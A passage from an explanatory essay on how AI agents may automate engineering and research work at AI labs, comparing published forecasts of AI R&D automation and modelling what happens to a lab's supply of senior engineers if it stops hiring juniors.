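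Some engineers may therefore be safer from replacement than some scientists. Epoch's "run" category includes keeping large clusters healthy, fully used and quick to recover. An engineer doing this work can't try fifty fixes on a cluster that is training the lab's next model, because each mistake is expensive. A scientist whose whole job is raising a score on small models does the kind of work agents do best. The engineer isn't entirely safe, since Claude needed only about two hours to diagnose the upgrade that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs. Still, the cost of a failed attempt seems a better guide to exposure than job title.

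### What forecasters expected

Published forecasts mostly have engineering automated before research. In 2024, Owen interviewed eight researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and all of them expected engineering to drive automation over the next five years. They considered engineering tasks easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and named reliability, open-ended planning and novelty among the obstacles to automation.

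The eight interviewees disagreed about the pace. Two expected agents to implement whole experiments from a description within five years, two expected only a modest effect, and four were in between. One called a 20–50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper limit. Six doubted that AI would soon do tasks like the sparse-attention example without help. Within two years, agents were able to do all the engineering for a research paper, so the interviewees were right about the order, but most were too cautious about the speed.

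AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI that does a lab's coding 30 times as fast as its best engineer. This includes coding experiments but not choosing which ones to run. Even so, two of the forecasters expected the first such system to have research taste at least as good as the median researcher's at a frontier lab.

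The AI Futures Project's successor model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), makes the order more explicit. Its "automated coder" can replace a lab's entire coding staff. The next milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", also matches the research taste of the lab's best researcher and makes all its human researchers obsolete. The time between the two milestones depends partly on how good the automated coder's research taste already is, how quickly that taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the lab.

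This model compares all coders with the single best researcher, so it doesn't show that researchers in general will outlast engineers. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, AI matches the median researcher's taste around the time it makes coding ten times faster, in May 2030. Most researchers could then lose their advantage soon after coders do, and only the best would keep it longer. The model doesn't distinguish junior engineers from senior ones, so it can't show whether juniors would be replaced first.

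Forecasters disagree about whether research taste and software engineering should be treated separately. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats them as one. It also criticises the AI Futures model for depending too heavily on one assumption about how quickly the length of tasks that AI can do will grow. Changing that assumption can move the model's forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

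### Where the next senior engineers would come from

Those dates matter to a lab that is deciding whether to hire juniors, because today's juniors are the next decade's senior staff. Suppose a lab has 100 senior engineers, 8% leave every year, and eight juniors a year become senior after four years of training. If the lab stops hiring juniors today, it will still have 100 senior engineers in four years, because the juniors it has already hired will keep getting promoted. Promotions then stop, and five years later the lab has 66 senior engineers. Any juniors it hired at that point would need four years of training to become senior.

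A single lab can avoid this by hiring experienced people from other companies. Many of Anthropic's engineers had worked elsewhere for years before they joined. But big technology companies have also cut entry-level hiring, and if every employer relies on the others to train people, there will eventually be too few experienced people to hire.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose training a junior costs a lab $200,000 and makes them worth $500,000 more to whoever employs them. If 30% leave for a rival, the lab expects to keep $350,000 of that value and will do the training. If 70% leave, it expects to keep only $150,000 and won't, even though the industry would still gain a net $300,000. Labs competing for the same small group of people are likely to have high departure rates.

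A lab that stops hiring juniors is therefore partly betting on when AI will be able to do senior work. A junior who joins in late 2026 and trains for four years becomes senior in late 2030. If agents can do all the coding by then, the lab has saved the cost of training, at least for engineers whose main job is writing code. If they can't until 2049, the lab will be short of senior staff for most of two decades. METR's point about how sensitive the forecasts are suggests that no lab can be confident which outcome to expect.

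Juniors may also learn less if agents do the tasks that used to teach them. An employee quoted by Anthropic said colleagues once did each other small favours, such as getting a script to run, and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". Newcomers also learned from those requests who knew what and why the code was written the way it was. Directing agents might teach judgement faster, because a junior sees the results of many more decisions in a year. Nobody seems to have measured this at a lab.

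In the Claude Code study, people got most of the benefit of expertise by reaching an intermediate level. This is somewhat reassuring, because training someone to that level takes less time than making them an expert. Anthropic suggests watching whether the gap between novices and experts narrows as models improve. If it does, models would be starting to supply judgement that now comes from people, and a lab would have less reason to train juniors or pay extra for seniors.
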